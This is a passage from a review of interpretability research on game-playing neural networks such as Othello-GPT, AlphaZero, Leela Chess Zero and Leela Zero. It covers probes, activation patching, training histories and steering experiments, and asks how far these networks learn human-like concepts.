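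"Emergent World Representations" compares two versions of Othello-GPT with the same architecture and training task. One was trained on 20 million random legal games of Othello, and the other on about 112,000 championship games between people. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games.

Li and colleagues then tried to decode whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% on both versions. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer, reduced the error to 1.7% on the version trained on random games and 9.4% on the one trained on championship games. The probes therefore decoded the board more accurately from the version trained without human games, but that version had also trained on nearly 180 times as many games. Neither version learned by self-play or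 was trained to win.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes can read the board accurately from Othello-GPT when each disc is labelled as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. On the version trained on random games, this change raised the probes' accuracy from at most 75% to 99.6%. The earlier, lower accuracy had made it look as if the network stored the board in a more complicated form.

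The two sets of labels contain the same information once you know whose turn it is, yet a linear probe can read only one of them. Write *m* = +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and *p* = +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour is their product:

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | *m* | *p* | Colour, *m* × *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
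| Black | Opponent | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Player to move | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the network stores *m* and *p*, and a linear probe computes *w*₁*m* + *w*₂*p* + *b*. This sum must be positive for both black rows and negative for both white rows. Adding the sums for the two black rows cancels *m* and *p* and leaves 2*b* > 0, while adding those for the two white rows leaves 2*b* < 0. No weights can satisfy both conditions, but a probe with an extra layer can compute the product of *m* and *p*.

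This also accounts for the 75%. On average, about 53% of the squares are empty. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on about 76% of squares (53% + 47%/2).

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses the new categories. They added the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations to switch a disc's owner, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also finds that discs are coded by owner, even in a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

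Anyone who can play Othello understands the distinction between "mine" and "theirs". It suits the task better than colour does, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when you state it in terms of owner. Researchers had assumed that the network tracked colour, and if they had used only linear probes with colour labels, they could have concluded that it had no clear picture of the board. A low score for textbook king safety in chess might also result from the choice of labels.

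AlphaGo Zero's designers noted that the rules of Go are nearly the same when the colours are swapped, and they gave the network separate input planes for its own stones and the opponent's. Finding "mine or theirs" inside AlphaGo Zero would therefore not count as a rediscovery, unlike in Othello-GPT.

Othello-GPT's internal board representation does not fully explain its predictions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating this board, then computing the legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Altering the board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

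### What a fair comparison would need

Othello-GPT comes closest to a controlled comparison of representations, because its two versions share an architecture and a training task. But the amount of training data differs enormously, and random games are a poor substitute for self-play. AlphaGo Zero did learn from self-play and shares an architecture with its human-trained counterpart, but the two learned from different targets, and the published comparison covers only their outputs. Maia-3 and Leela-CF share a general design but differ in size, inputs and targets, and only Maia-3 has published features. The networks that learned from engines have no human-trained or self-play counterparts in these studies.

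None of these studies compares the activations of two networks that differ only in whose games they learned from. Chessformer would be a good starting point. Researchers could train two copies of the same size, one on positions from human games and the other on an equal number of positions from self-play. Both copies would predict the move played and the result, with no rating input and no search probabilities. Researchers would then apply the same probes and sparse decomposition to both networks, using positions from both sources. The people labeling the features would not know which network each feature came from.

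Playing strength is the hardest thing to match. Games from an early self-play checkpoint would be closer to human strength, but they may contain odd mistakes that people don't make. Using only strong players' games would also narrow the gap, but there are fewer of them. Each kind of network would also need several training runs, because even two self-play networks will differ somewhat if they start from different random weights. A difference between the two kinds of network could be attributed to human games only if it were larger than the variation between runs.

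## What training records and games show

People have written down chess games for more than 500 years, so a program's moves are easier to compare with human play than its activations are. Researchers can also save the games a system plays at each stage of training and check whether it picks up ideas in the order people did. These games show what the whole system does, usually the network and the search together, so they are less direct evidence about the network's concepts than probes are.

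### Corner sequences in Go

Silver and colleagues noted when AlphaGo Zero first played each of five joseki common in professional games, and all five appeared during the three-day training run. That alone is weak evidence. The program played about 68,000 games an hour, each with four corners, and random noise in its move choices could produce a short sequence by accident. The five are also selected examples, so they don't show how many well-known joseki the program never played.

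After 10 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero most often played a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player puts a stone on the third line from both edges, inside a corner where the opponent is already established. Professionals often play this sequence too, but AlphaGo Zero later found a new variation and preferred that. In this case, at least, it reached human theory and then went beyond it. It may still have judged corners by human standards, since a stronger player with the same ideas about territory and influence would also find better moves.

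Its full games also developed in a fairly human way. In a sample game from the third hour, both sides greedily captured stones, as beginners do. By hour 19, the play showed the basics of territory, influence, and life and death (whether a surrounded group can avoid capture). A game from hour 70 had several battles at once, and White won by half a point.

### Ladders came late

Ladders did not fit this human-like order. They are often the first tactic a beginner learns, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes, but Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

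Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, report that Facebook's replication also learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them. They followed 100 ladder positions through training. According to an extract from the paper in *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a Go forum thread, ladder play improved while the size of the training adjustments stayed constant, got worse after the researchers reduced it, and then recovered. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally helped, but mistakes remained. An early version still won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In some of these games its value output dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues link to weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals couldn't keep their advantage.

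Facebook AI (2019) points out that ladders depend on anticipation more than many other sequences do, and that human Go players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead. Looking that far ahead in a ladder is not very hard for a person, because the same situation recurs one space further along the diagonal and the player can follow the line across the board by eye. A network guiding a search has to get each step right. If its policy output picked the right move 80% of the time, it would get through 30 moves about once in 800 attempts. Search improves these odds by trying alternatives, but a network that has only half learned ladders still wins few games with them, so training may have little to build on.

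It is hard to tell from the moves alone whether the network lacks the concept or the search fails to use it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested the network separately, in effect by training a probe to predict whether the chased stones would escape. The probe used about 1.65 million ladders from recorded games, half of them escapes. Like the ELF OpenGo results, the tests showed that AlphaZero-like networks struggle to recognise ladders fully. Tomlin and colleagues found that ladders were easier to decode from ELF than from their imitation network, which often misplayed them. Networks that play ladders poorly therefore also seem to represent them poorly.

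### First moves in chess

In the first AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues took the 12 chess openings that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database. AlphaZero discovered all 12 by itself and played them frequently during training. This is a fairer test than the five joseki because the researchers chose the openings by how often people had played them.

McGrath and colleagues tracked the policy output's opening preferences in more detail. These preferences stayed roughly uniform for the first 25,000 training steps. Standard openings then took over between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, around the time probes began to decode many concepts. For example, the combined probability of four classical replies to 1. e4, out of 20 possible moves, rose from 20% to 80%. The exact timing depends on training settings such as the interval between updates to the network that generates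 the program's games, which was 1,000 steps.

To compare this with human history, they measured the variety of first moves by its entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of move *i*. White has 20 legal first moves, so if all are equally likely, the entropy is

$$20\times\tfrac{1}{20}\times\log_2 20=4.32\text{ bits.}$$

An untrained network starts at about this level. Raising 2 to the power of *H* converts the entropy back into a number of equally likely moves.

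| | Entropy in bits | Equally likely moves with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

In recorded games from before 1800, players nearly always opened with 1. e4. The entropy of their first moves was 0.33 bits, the same as a 94% to 6% split between two moves. Later players took up 1. d4, and then more flexible moves such as 1. c4 and 1. Nf3.

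AlphaZero narrowed its choices while people widened theirs. Much of this difference follows from the starting points. AlphaZero's entropy began at the maximum and could only fall, while that of early human players was close to zero and had almost no room to fall. The gap between them shrank from about 4 bits to about 1. McGrath and colleagues, however, call the reason for the opposite trends unclear and allow that it could reflect a fundamental difference between people and neural networks.

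The two records also measure different things. AlphaZero's record follows a single player from its first random moves, whereas the human record begins with relatively expert players and pools many people. If half of all players always opened with 1. e4 and the other half with 1. d4, the pooled entropy would be 1 bit, even though no player ever varied their opening. The earliest human figure is based on only 135 games from four centuries, compared with roughly 10,000 games per decade for the 20th century.

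Noise in self-play complicates the comparison further. To make the program explore, the designers mix random noise into the move probabilities that guide its search, giving the noise a quarter of the weight. For the first 30 moves of a game, counting both sides, the program also picks moves at random in proportion to their search visits. After that, it always plays the most visited move. The policy output learns from these searches, so it keeps some probability on every first move, even bad ones.

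A little exploration can raise entropy a lot. A player who always opens with 1. e4 has an entropy of 0 bits, and moving 10% of the probability evenly to the other 19 moves raises it to 0.89 bits. Deliberate exploration could therefore explain much of the remaining gap between AlphaZero and modern masters. McGrath and colleagues also warn against reading too much into AlphaZero's late preference for 1. d4.

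### Four runs of the Ruy Lopez

In the Ruy Lopez, one of the most studied openings, White's third move puts a bishop on b5, where it attacks a knight that defends Black's central pawn. Black's two main replies are the Berlin defence, 3...Nf6, which brings out the other knight, and 3...a6, which challenges the bishop with a pawn. For many years, players thought the Berlin was slightly worse. Then Vladimir Kramnik, a world champion and a co-author of the AlphaZero study, advocated it at the top level, and many experts now consider the two replies equally good.

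McGrath and colleagues compared the policy output's preferences in four training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

The system chose the Berlin in two runs and 3...a6 in two others, each time by a wide margin. In the run the researchers followed most closely, the preference for the Berlin formed quickly, after around 100,000 steps, while human players took far longer to appreciate it.

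The training loop alone can make a network commit strongly to one of two equal moves. Suppose the policy output gives each reply 50%, and the search's value estimate for the Berlin happens to be 0.02 higher on the scale from −1 to +1. With the search rule given earlier, *c* set to 1 and 800 simulations, the Berlin gets about 63% of the visits. If the network learns that proportion and the small difference in value persists, the next search gives the Berlin about 74%. Over many rounds, a chance difference early in training could grow into a preference of 90%.

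McGrath and colleagues take the split as evidence that there are multiple paths to chess mastery, and as support for the human view that neither reply is clearly better. The split is only weak evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about concepts, because two players with identical concepts can choose differently between equal moves. The runs also converge on the same two replies as the serious options. A split between a good move and a bad one would be better evidence that separate runs had learned different things.

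### A grandmaster reads the games

Kramnik also reviewed 100 games from each of three pairings of checkpoints from a single training run. He assessed the games before seeing the study's other results, so those results could not influence him.

| Training steps | Result for the later version | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 v. 32,000 | 100 wins | The earlier version has only a crude idea of what pieces are worth and loses material in bad exchanges |
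| 32,000 v. 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The later version understands king safety better; the earlier one underestimates its opponent's attacks and overestimates its own |
| 64,000 v. 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | The later version knows much better which attacks will work, so it can accept a sacrifice, defend and win |

The published results for the last pairing add up to only 80 games.

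Kramnik's order, material first and king safety later, matches the order in which these concepts came to predict the value output. Since he worked from the games alone, the agreement strengthens both findings. But he was only one reader, and McGrath and colleagues do not report hiding which checkpoint was which. A reader who knows which version trained longer will look for signs of progress. In a stricter test, several grandmasters would put unlabelled games in order of training.

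Kramnik could also describe only differences he recognised. He remarked that the version at 64,000 steps seemed somewhat stronger in all aspects. It would give that impression if it had become better at using familiar ideas, but it might also do so if it had learned an idea that has no name.

### Does tactical skill come first?

Chess players distinguish tactics, which are short forcing sequences that win material or give checkmate, from positional play, which builds up small long-term advantages. Kramnik thought that AlphaZero acquired tactical skill first. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this order results from how the search changes during training. At first, the policy output spreads its probability over many moves, so the search is wide and shallow. As the policy output learns to discard bad moves, the search can look further ahead, which positional play requires.

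To test this, Kramnik chose ten openings that usually lead to tactical games, such as the King's Indian defence, and ten that lead to quieter ones, such as the Queen's gambit declined. Checkpoints played 100 games from each opening, at about a second per move.

| Match and type of opening | Won by later version | Drawn | Lost | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 v. 64,000 steps, tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
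| 32,000 v. 64,000 steps, positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 v. 128,000 steps, tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 v. 128,000 steps, positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The later version's lead was bigger in tactical openings both times, by 22 and 29 Elo points. McGrath and colleagues call this "circumstantial evidence" that tactical skill develops earlier or faster.

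The match results may overstate how much more the later version improved in tactical openings than in positional ones. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored 89.1% in tactical openings and 87.7% in positional ones in the first match. With 1,000 games of each type, chance could easily produce such a difference. The gap in the second match, 70.6% against 67.0%, is harder to attribute to chance, but quiet openings lead to more draws, and draws pull any Elo difference towards zero. Among the decisive games in that match, the later version won 91% in the positional openings and 81% in the tactical ones.

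The test also measures improvement between checkpoints, not which skill AlphaZero learned first. If AlphaZero had learned tactics early and positional play late, the tactical lead should have shrunk relative to the positional lead by the second match, but it did not.

### From moves to concepts

A system's moves depend on its aims as well as its concepts. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, observe that earlier Go programs stop competing for every point in the endgame when the result is hard to reverse, unlike human players. As with the Hex agent's pointless moves, the cause may be a reward that ignores the margin, not a poor understanding of the endgame. Liu and Wang's own program, QZero, learns by self-play without tree search during training. They gave it a reward for winning that grows with the margin:

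$$5+2\log_{10}(1+\text{margin})$$

A win by half a point earns a reward of 5.35, and a win by 49.5 points earns 8.41. Rewarding larger wins more can change how a program plays the endgame even if its understanding of the endgame stays the same.

Good moves are also ambiguous evidence that a network has a concept. Lovering and colleagues treat success on their Hex tests as necessary but not sufficient for having one. If AlphaZero sacrifices a knight, Kramnik can't tell from the move alone whether its network represents the enemy king as exposed or its search happened to find a checkmate six moves later.

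## Intervening on networks to see whether concepts are used

Researchers can switch off a program's search and change its network's activations to test more directly whether the network uses a concept. Neither the program's moves nor a probe's success can show that it does.

Nanda and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Othello-GPT. They changed the network's internal representation of who owned a disc, and its predictions changed to match. Othello makes the test easy because the rules determine exactly which moves should become legal. The rules of chess don't determine how a network should respond to a less safe king, so experiments on chess and Go need more elaborate comparisons.

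### Patching and ablation

Activation patching uses two positions that differ in one detail. For example, a knight sacrifice might win in the original position but fail if one enemy pawn stood elsewhere. The researcher runs the network on the altered position and records its activations, then runs it on the original position but replaces some of the activations, such as those for one square at one layer, with the recorded ones. If the network then gives the sacrifice a much lower probability, the replaced activations must have carried information about the pawn that later layers rely on. Ablation is a cruder method that replaces the activations with zeros.

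Researchers usually measure the effect by the change in the move's log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is its probability. On this scale, a fall from 50% to 13% counts the same as a fall from 5% to 0.8%, so the measure also works for moves that were unlikely to begin with.

In an invented network, two activations *a* and *b* set the log-odds of the sacrifice to 3*a* + *b* − 1.1. In the original position, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.4. In the altered position, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.3.

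| Intervention | *a* | *b* | Log-odds | Probability | Reduction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 88% | |
| Patch *a* | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 40% | 2.4 |
| Patch *b* | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 87% | 0.1 |
| Ablate *a* | 0 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 33% | 2.7 |
| Ablate *b* | 0.9 | 0 | 1.6 | 83% | 0.4 |

Patching *b* has almost no effect because *b* hardly differs between the two positions. Ablating *b* has a larger effect because it also removes what *b* contributes in both positions. Patching therefore tests for particular information, which depends on the altered position chosen.

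### Calculation without search

Chess players use the word "calculation" for working out a sequence of moves in their heads. Probes for mate threats had already suggested that AlphaZero's network can do one step of calculation by itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela Chess Zero's network relies on representations of later moves when it runs without search. The version they tested learned to match the results of an earlier Leela network's searches, so its training was one step removed from self-play but still involved no human games.

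The positions were puzzles from the website Lichess, which come from human games and have one best line of play. The player makes the only winning move, the opponent replies, and the player then needs the right follow-up. Jenner and colleagues discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, because a simple rule of thumb might solve it. To keep the line close to forced, they also required the full network to give each of those moves at least 50% and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles remained. In 83% of these, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent is capturing a sacrificed piece.

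To find the altered positions, the researchers tried a few hundred small changes to each board, such as removing a pawn or moving a piece, and discarded the illegal ones. They kept changes that pushed the full network's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly affected the small network. A change that affects both networks may matter for an obvious reason, such as a new pawn that guards the square where the piece lands, while one that affects only the full network is more likely to disrupt something later in the sequence of moves.

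In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The altered position differs only at h6. The researchers patched one square at a time, at every layer. In the early layers, h6 inevitably mattered most. In the late layers, g6 mattered most, because the network computes a move's probability partly from the square where the piece lands. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook would later give checkmate.

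The same pattern held on average. Patching the follow-up's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the winning move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square outside these three averaged only 0.55. The landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own, even in puzzles where it differed from the first move's landing square. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles.

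They then looked for how information about the follow-up reaches the first move. Each of the network's 360 attention heads computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, about 1.5 million in total, which set how much information each square receives from every other. One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often carries information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting the single weight for that connection to zero lowered the winning move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

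Other heads carry information along the paths that pieces take. By inspecting attention patterns, the researchers identified 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the follow-up was a rook move, for example, they cut the information flowing out of its landing square through the rook heads, which should hide what the rook would do there. Such cuts lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

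So the network seems to compute the effect of a rook on h4 and then carry the result back to the knight move, much as a player would. However, Leela's input lists, for each square, the squares that some kind of piece could reach from it in one move, so the network didn't have to discover these paths, only learn which pieces use which ones.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to name the follow-up from the activations. Write **h**ᵧ for the activations on square *y* and *t*₁ for the first move's landing square. The probe gives each square a probability of being the follow-up's landing square *t*₃:

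$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\mathbf{h}_y^\top U^\top V\,\mathbf{h}_{t_1}\big)$$

*U* and *V* are matrices of fitted weights. The form is modeled on how an attention head scores a pair of squares. The probe found the right square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

Patching, ablation and probing all identified the same squares, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of one method. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to need calculation, so the study can't show how often the network calculates in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line per puzzle, whereas a player usually compares several.

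### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the player's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh of the line, counting the opponent's). Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead. Accuracy for the fourth move was low but still higher than on a random network. Patching the landing square of the player's third move lowered the odds of the correct first move in most types of puzzle.

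The effect of a later move depended on the pattern of captures before it. The effect was strong when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved somewhere else. It was moderate when three consecutive moves went to different squares, and weak when the player moved to the square the opponent had just occupied, as in a recapture. The attention head L12H12 followed the same pattern whether these moves came first or later in the line. L12H12 was also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 was more active in other lines.

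The network reuses the same component for moves at different depths, as a general method of calculation would. But the results also vary with whether the line ends in mate and whether the last move was a recapture, which should make little difference to a general method. That variation fits Freeborn's account of fragmented competence better. Cruz concludes that the experiments don't show whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

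Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This suggests that the network represents follow-ups for both lines at once, which goes beyond what Jenner and colleagues had shown. It need not mean that the network explicitly compares the lines. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so when two moves share nearly all of the probability, weakening either one strengthens the other.

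### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues examined what happens to a solution after the network calculates it but before the output. They stopped the network after each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, and computed move probabilities from the resulting internal state. This gave one policy per layer. The policies then played a tournament, always choosing their most probable move.

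| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

Playing strength rises quickly across the early layers, hardly changes in the middle ones and then climbs steeply. In one puzzle that the network solves with a knight sacrifice, the earliest layers favoured a queen move and then a capture. The sacrifice first ranked highest at layer 6. A queen check and later a quiet rook move each displaced it before it ranked highest from layer 13 onward. A chess teacher would recognise most of these stages. The ratings probably understate what the middle layers contain, though, because those layers were never trained to output a move.

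The network often ranks the solution to a puzzle first at some middle layer but not in its final output. This happens in the 8,648 puzzles described earlier, most of which involve sacrifices. In one of them, Black can give up the queen with check and mate with a rook on the next move. The queen sacrifice has a probability of 57% after layer 13, but only 36.0% in the final output, just below a quiet pawn move at 36.1%. Yet when the network evaluates the position after each move, its value output gives Black a 99.3% chance of winning after the sacrifice and 0.2% after the pawn move.

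### Is the solution there for the right reason?

A middle layer might favour the winning move without calculating anything, simply because it favours captures and checks. In these puzzles, 77.9% of the solutions are captures and 76.9% are checks. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the overridden puzzles. The square where the follow-up move lands again had an outsized effect in the middle layers. A probe could read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solves.

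They also tested whether the middle-layer solution depends on calculation. They took 2,068 puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the right move still led after layer 13. Then they cut the weight in L12H12 that carries information from the follow-up to the first move, and checked whether the right move lost its lead at that layer.

| Weights set to zero | Right move loses its lead |
|---|---|
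| The look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other weight in each of these two heads | 7.5% |

Calculation contributes to many of these solutions. But in more than half of the puzzles, the right move kept its lead even after both cuts. The information may have reached the move by another route, as Sandmann and colleagues suggest, or the move may have led for a simpler reason.

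### Steering against caution

If the network has found the sacrifice, something must push it down again. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, and measured it with Stockfish 8's scores for king safety and threats. For each legal move *m*, they computed how much the move changes a score, Δ*c*ₘ. They then averaged over the moves, weighted by the probability π that layer ℓ gives them:

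$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

If a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10, a layer that assigns them probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average change in king safety of −25 points. Swapping the probabilities raises the average to −5. On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

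This evidence is still correlational, so the researchers intervened on the network. They calculated which small change to the activations at a given layer would most increase the final policy's preference for a concept, and averaged it over squares and positions. The result is a list of 768 numbers, one for each activation on a square. Adding a multiple of this list to the activations on every square steers the network towards the concept, and subtracting it steers the network away. Researchers who look for concepts without human labels steer networks in a similar way.

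The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 overridden puzzles, leaving out 53 used to choose the setting.

This kind of steering is designed to change how much the network favours safe moves, which does not guarantee that it will find the right risky move. Each puzzle has one clearly winning move, and the steering numbers came from ordinary engine games that contain no information about the solutions. A general preference for risk would often select the wrong sacrifice. The recoveries therefore suggest that the right one was already available inside the network and that a preference against risk was preventing the network from choosing it.

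Leela's preference for the quiet move is also a mistake by the standard of its own training, which teaches the network to match the results of its search. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the puzzles, and the search gave the solution 93.1% of its visits on average. The network would therefore have learned to play the sacrifice if these positions had come up in training.

Human players make this kind of error too. Keeping material and guarding the king is good advice in most positions, but a player who follows it too closely will turn down a winning sacrifice. The override happens mostly in the last layer, but that layer also raises the policy's strength by about 600 Elo points, so it improves play overall. These results are the best evidence so far that a self-play system can form something like a familiar principle of good play, rely on it, and apply it in positions where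 it is wrong.

It is less clear how closely this principle matches the human concept of safety. In 98.3% of the overridden puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that steering against a safety concept may just favour such moves, whatever their risk. With the same setting, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering does more than remove an override. The steering numbers came from the network's choice of moves, not from a representation of king safety located in its activations. A more direct test would shift the activations along the weights of a king-safety probe. The researchers found overridden solutions in several other Leela networks but ran the steering experiments on only one.

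### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

The ladder in Go is a more sharply defined concept. A ladder works unless the fleeing side has a stone in its path, called a ladder breaker. Haoxing Du chose Leela Zero for *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* because, unlike KataGo, it does not receive information about ladders in its input.

Du made 50 pairs of boards that were identical except that one had a ladder breaker. Without the breaker, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7%. With the breaker, the figure was 3.4%. Du then patched activations from the board with the breaker into the board without it, and measured how much of this difference appeared:

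$$\text{effect}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{clear}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}}-\ell_{\text{clear}}}$$

Each ℓ is the logarithm of the ladder move's probability. An effect of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means the network responded as if the breaker were there.

Leela Zero has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, which are grids of numbers the size of the board. Patching channel 118 alone in the first five layers replaces only 1,805 numbers, but it had an effect of 79.9%, lowering the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

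The signal also appears about as early as it could. Information in this network can travel at most two points per layer in each direction, so in one example the breaker could not affect the ladder move until the fourth layer, and by then the judgement was nearly complete. Du had hoped to find the network playing out the ladder internally, move by move, but concluded that it reads ladders with simple heuristics. A few channels looked as if they were playing out the ladder, but they did not affect the ladder move.

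Channel 118 isn't a ladder detector either. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder, the move probabilities changed completely, but the channel's activations stayed almost the same. The channel may register something like the presence of an enemy stone further along the diagonal. Other parts of the network may then combine this signal with evidence that a ladder has begun. A probe for ladder breakers would probably have succeeded on this channel, and a researcher could easily have taken that as proof of a ladder concept.

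People use a similar shortcut when they glance along the diagonal to see whether a stone is in the way. But a person who understands ladders can apply the idea in any direction and at any length. Leela Zero has separate mechanisms for the four diagonal directions, each apparently with its own early breaker signal. It was also much less accurate on ladders that had already run for shorter or longer than the two lengths Du used. Du's explanation for the long ones is that they rarely appear in training, because players almost never play ladders out. The network therefore has a usable part of the human concept, made up of separate versions that each cover a limited set of cases.

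How the network computes even this part is still mostly unknown. Du traced the formation of the breaker signal to 154 combinations of layer and channel, but those accounted for only about 40% of the signal's effect.

Leela Zero stores some familiar information in strange ways. It uses the top edge of the board to store information about whether to pass, and checkerboard patterns to store information about who is winning. Du used the first discovery to construct a position in which the network was about twice as likely to pass as it otherwise would be, an effect no one would have predicted from Go concepts.

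### Do interventions just confuse the network?

The main objection to all these experiments, which McGrath and colleagues raised, is that altered activations may be unlike any that occur in play. After a patch, one square carries the information that a follow-up fails while the other 63 still carry the original position, a mixture that no real board produces. If the winning move then becomes less probable, the network may be responding to this inconsistency rather than to the loss of the original information.

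Patching limits the problem by taking replacement activations from another legal position, so each one is at least a value the network can produce. Setting activations to zero doesn't guarantee this, and Du considers replacing them with activations from a different input more principled. Leela's input also complicates patching because it includes the seven previous positions, and an altered board has no real history. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned their network to ignore the history. Sandmann and colleagues kept the history, then repeated the patching twice, once with copies of the current position in place of the history and once with the fine-tuned network. The results were qualitatively the same.

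Another safeguard is to disturb the network equally somewhere else and compare the effects. Jenner and colleagues compared the follow-up square with every other square, and the look-ahead weight with the other weights in its attention head. Sandmann and colleagues compared steering with safety concepts to steering with 50 random lists of numbers, scaled to the same size and with the strength chosen in the same way. The safety concepts did substantially better. To avoid overstating any concept's effect, they chose each steering strength on one half of the puzzles and measured its effect on the other half, over 200 random splits.

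These controls show that the location and direction of a change matter, but a network could still be more easily confused in some places than in others. Results are hardest to dismiss as confusion when the intervention made the network do something specific and sensible. Nanda and colleagues' edits produced legal moves for the altered board. Steering made Leela solve more puzzles, whereas damage alone should make it solve fewer. By this standard, the evidence for the preference against risk is stronger than the evidence for look-ahead, which is mostly that correct moves became less likely.

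An intervention with no effect is harder to interpret, because another part of the network can compensate. In Leela, L13H3 does part of the same job as L12H12, so disabling only one of them underestimates how much the network depends on look-ahead. If a network stores a concept in several places, disabling them one at a time could leave the output unchanged even though the network uses the concept.

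## Searching a network for concepts without human labels

Probes find only concepts that somebody has already defined, so researchers also look for patterns that recur in a network's activations and then try to work out what those patterns mean.

### Factors in AlphaZero's layers

AlphaZero's network holds 256 numbers for each square at each layer, none of them negative. McGrath and colleagues looked for a short list of patterns, called factors, that could approximately rebuild all these numbers. They took 10,000 random positions, which have 640,000 squares between them, and stacked the activations from one layer into a matrix **Z** with one row per square. Non-negative matrix factorisation then finds the two smaller matrices that minimise

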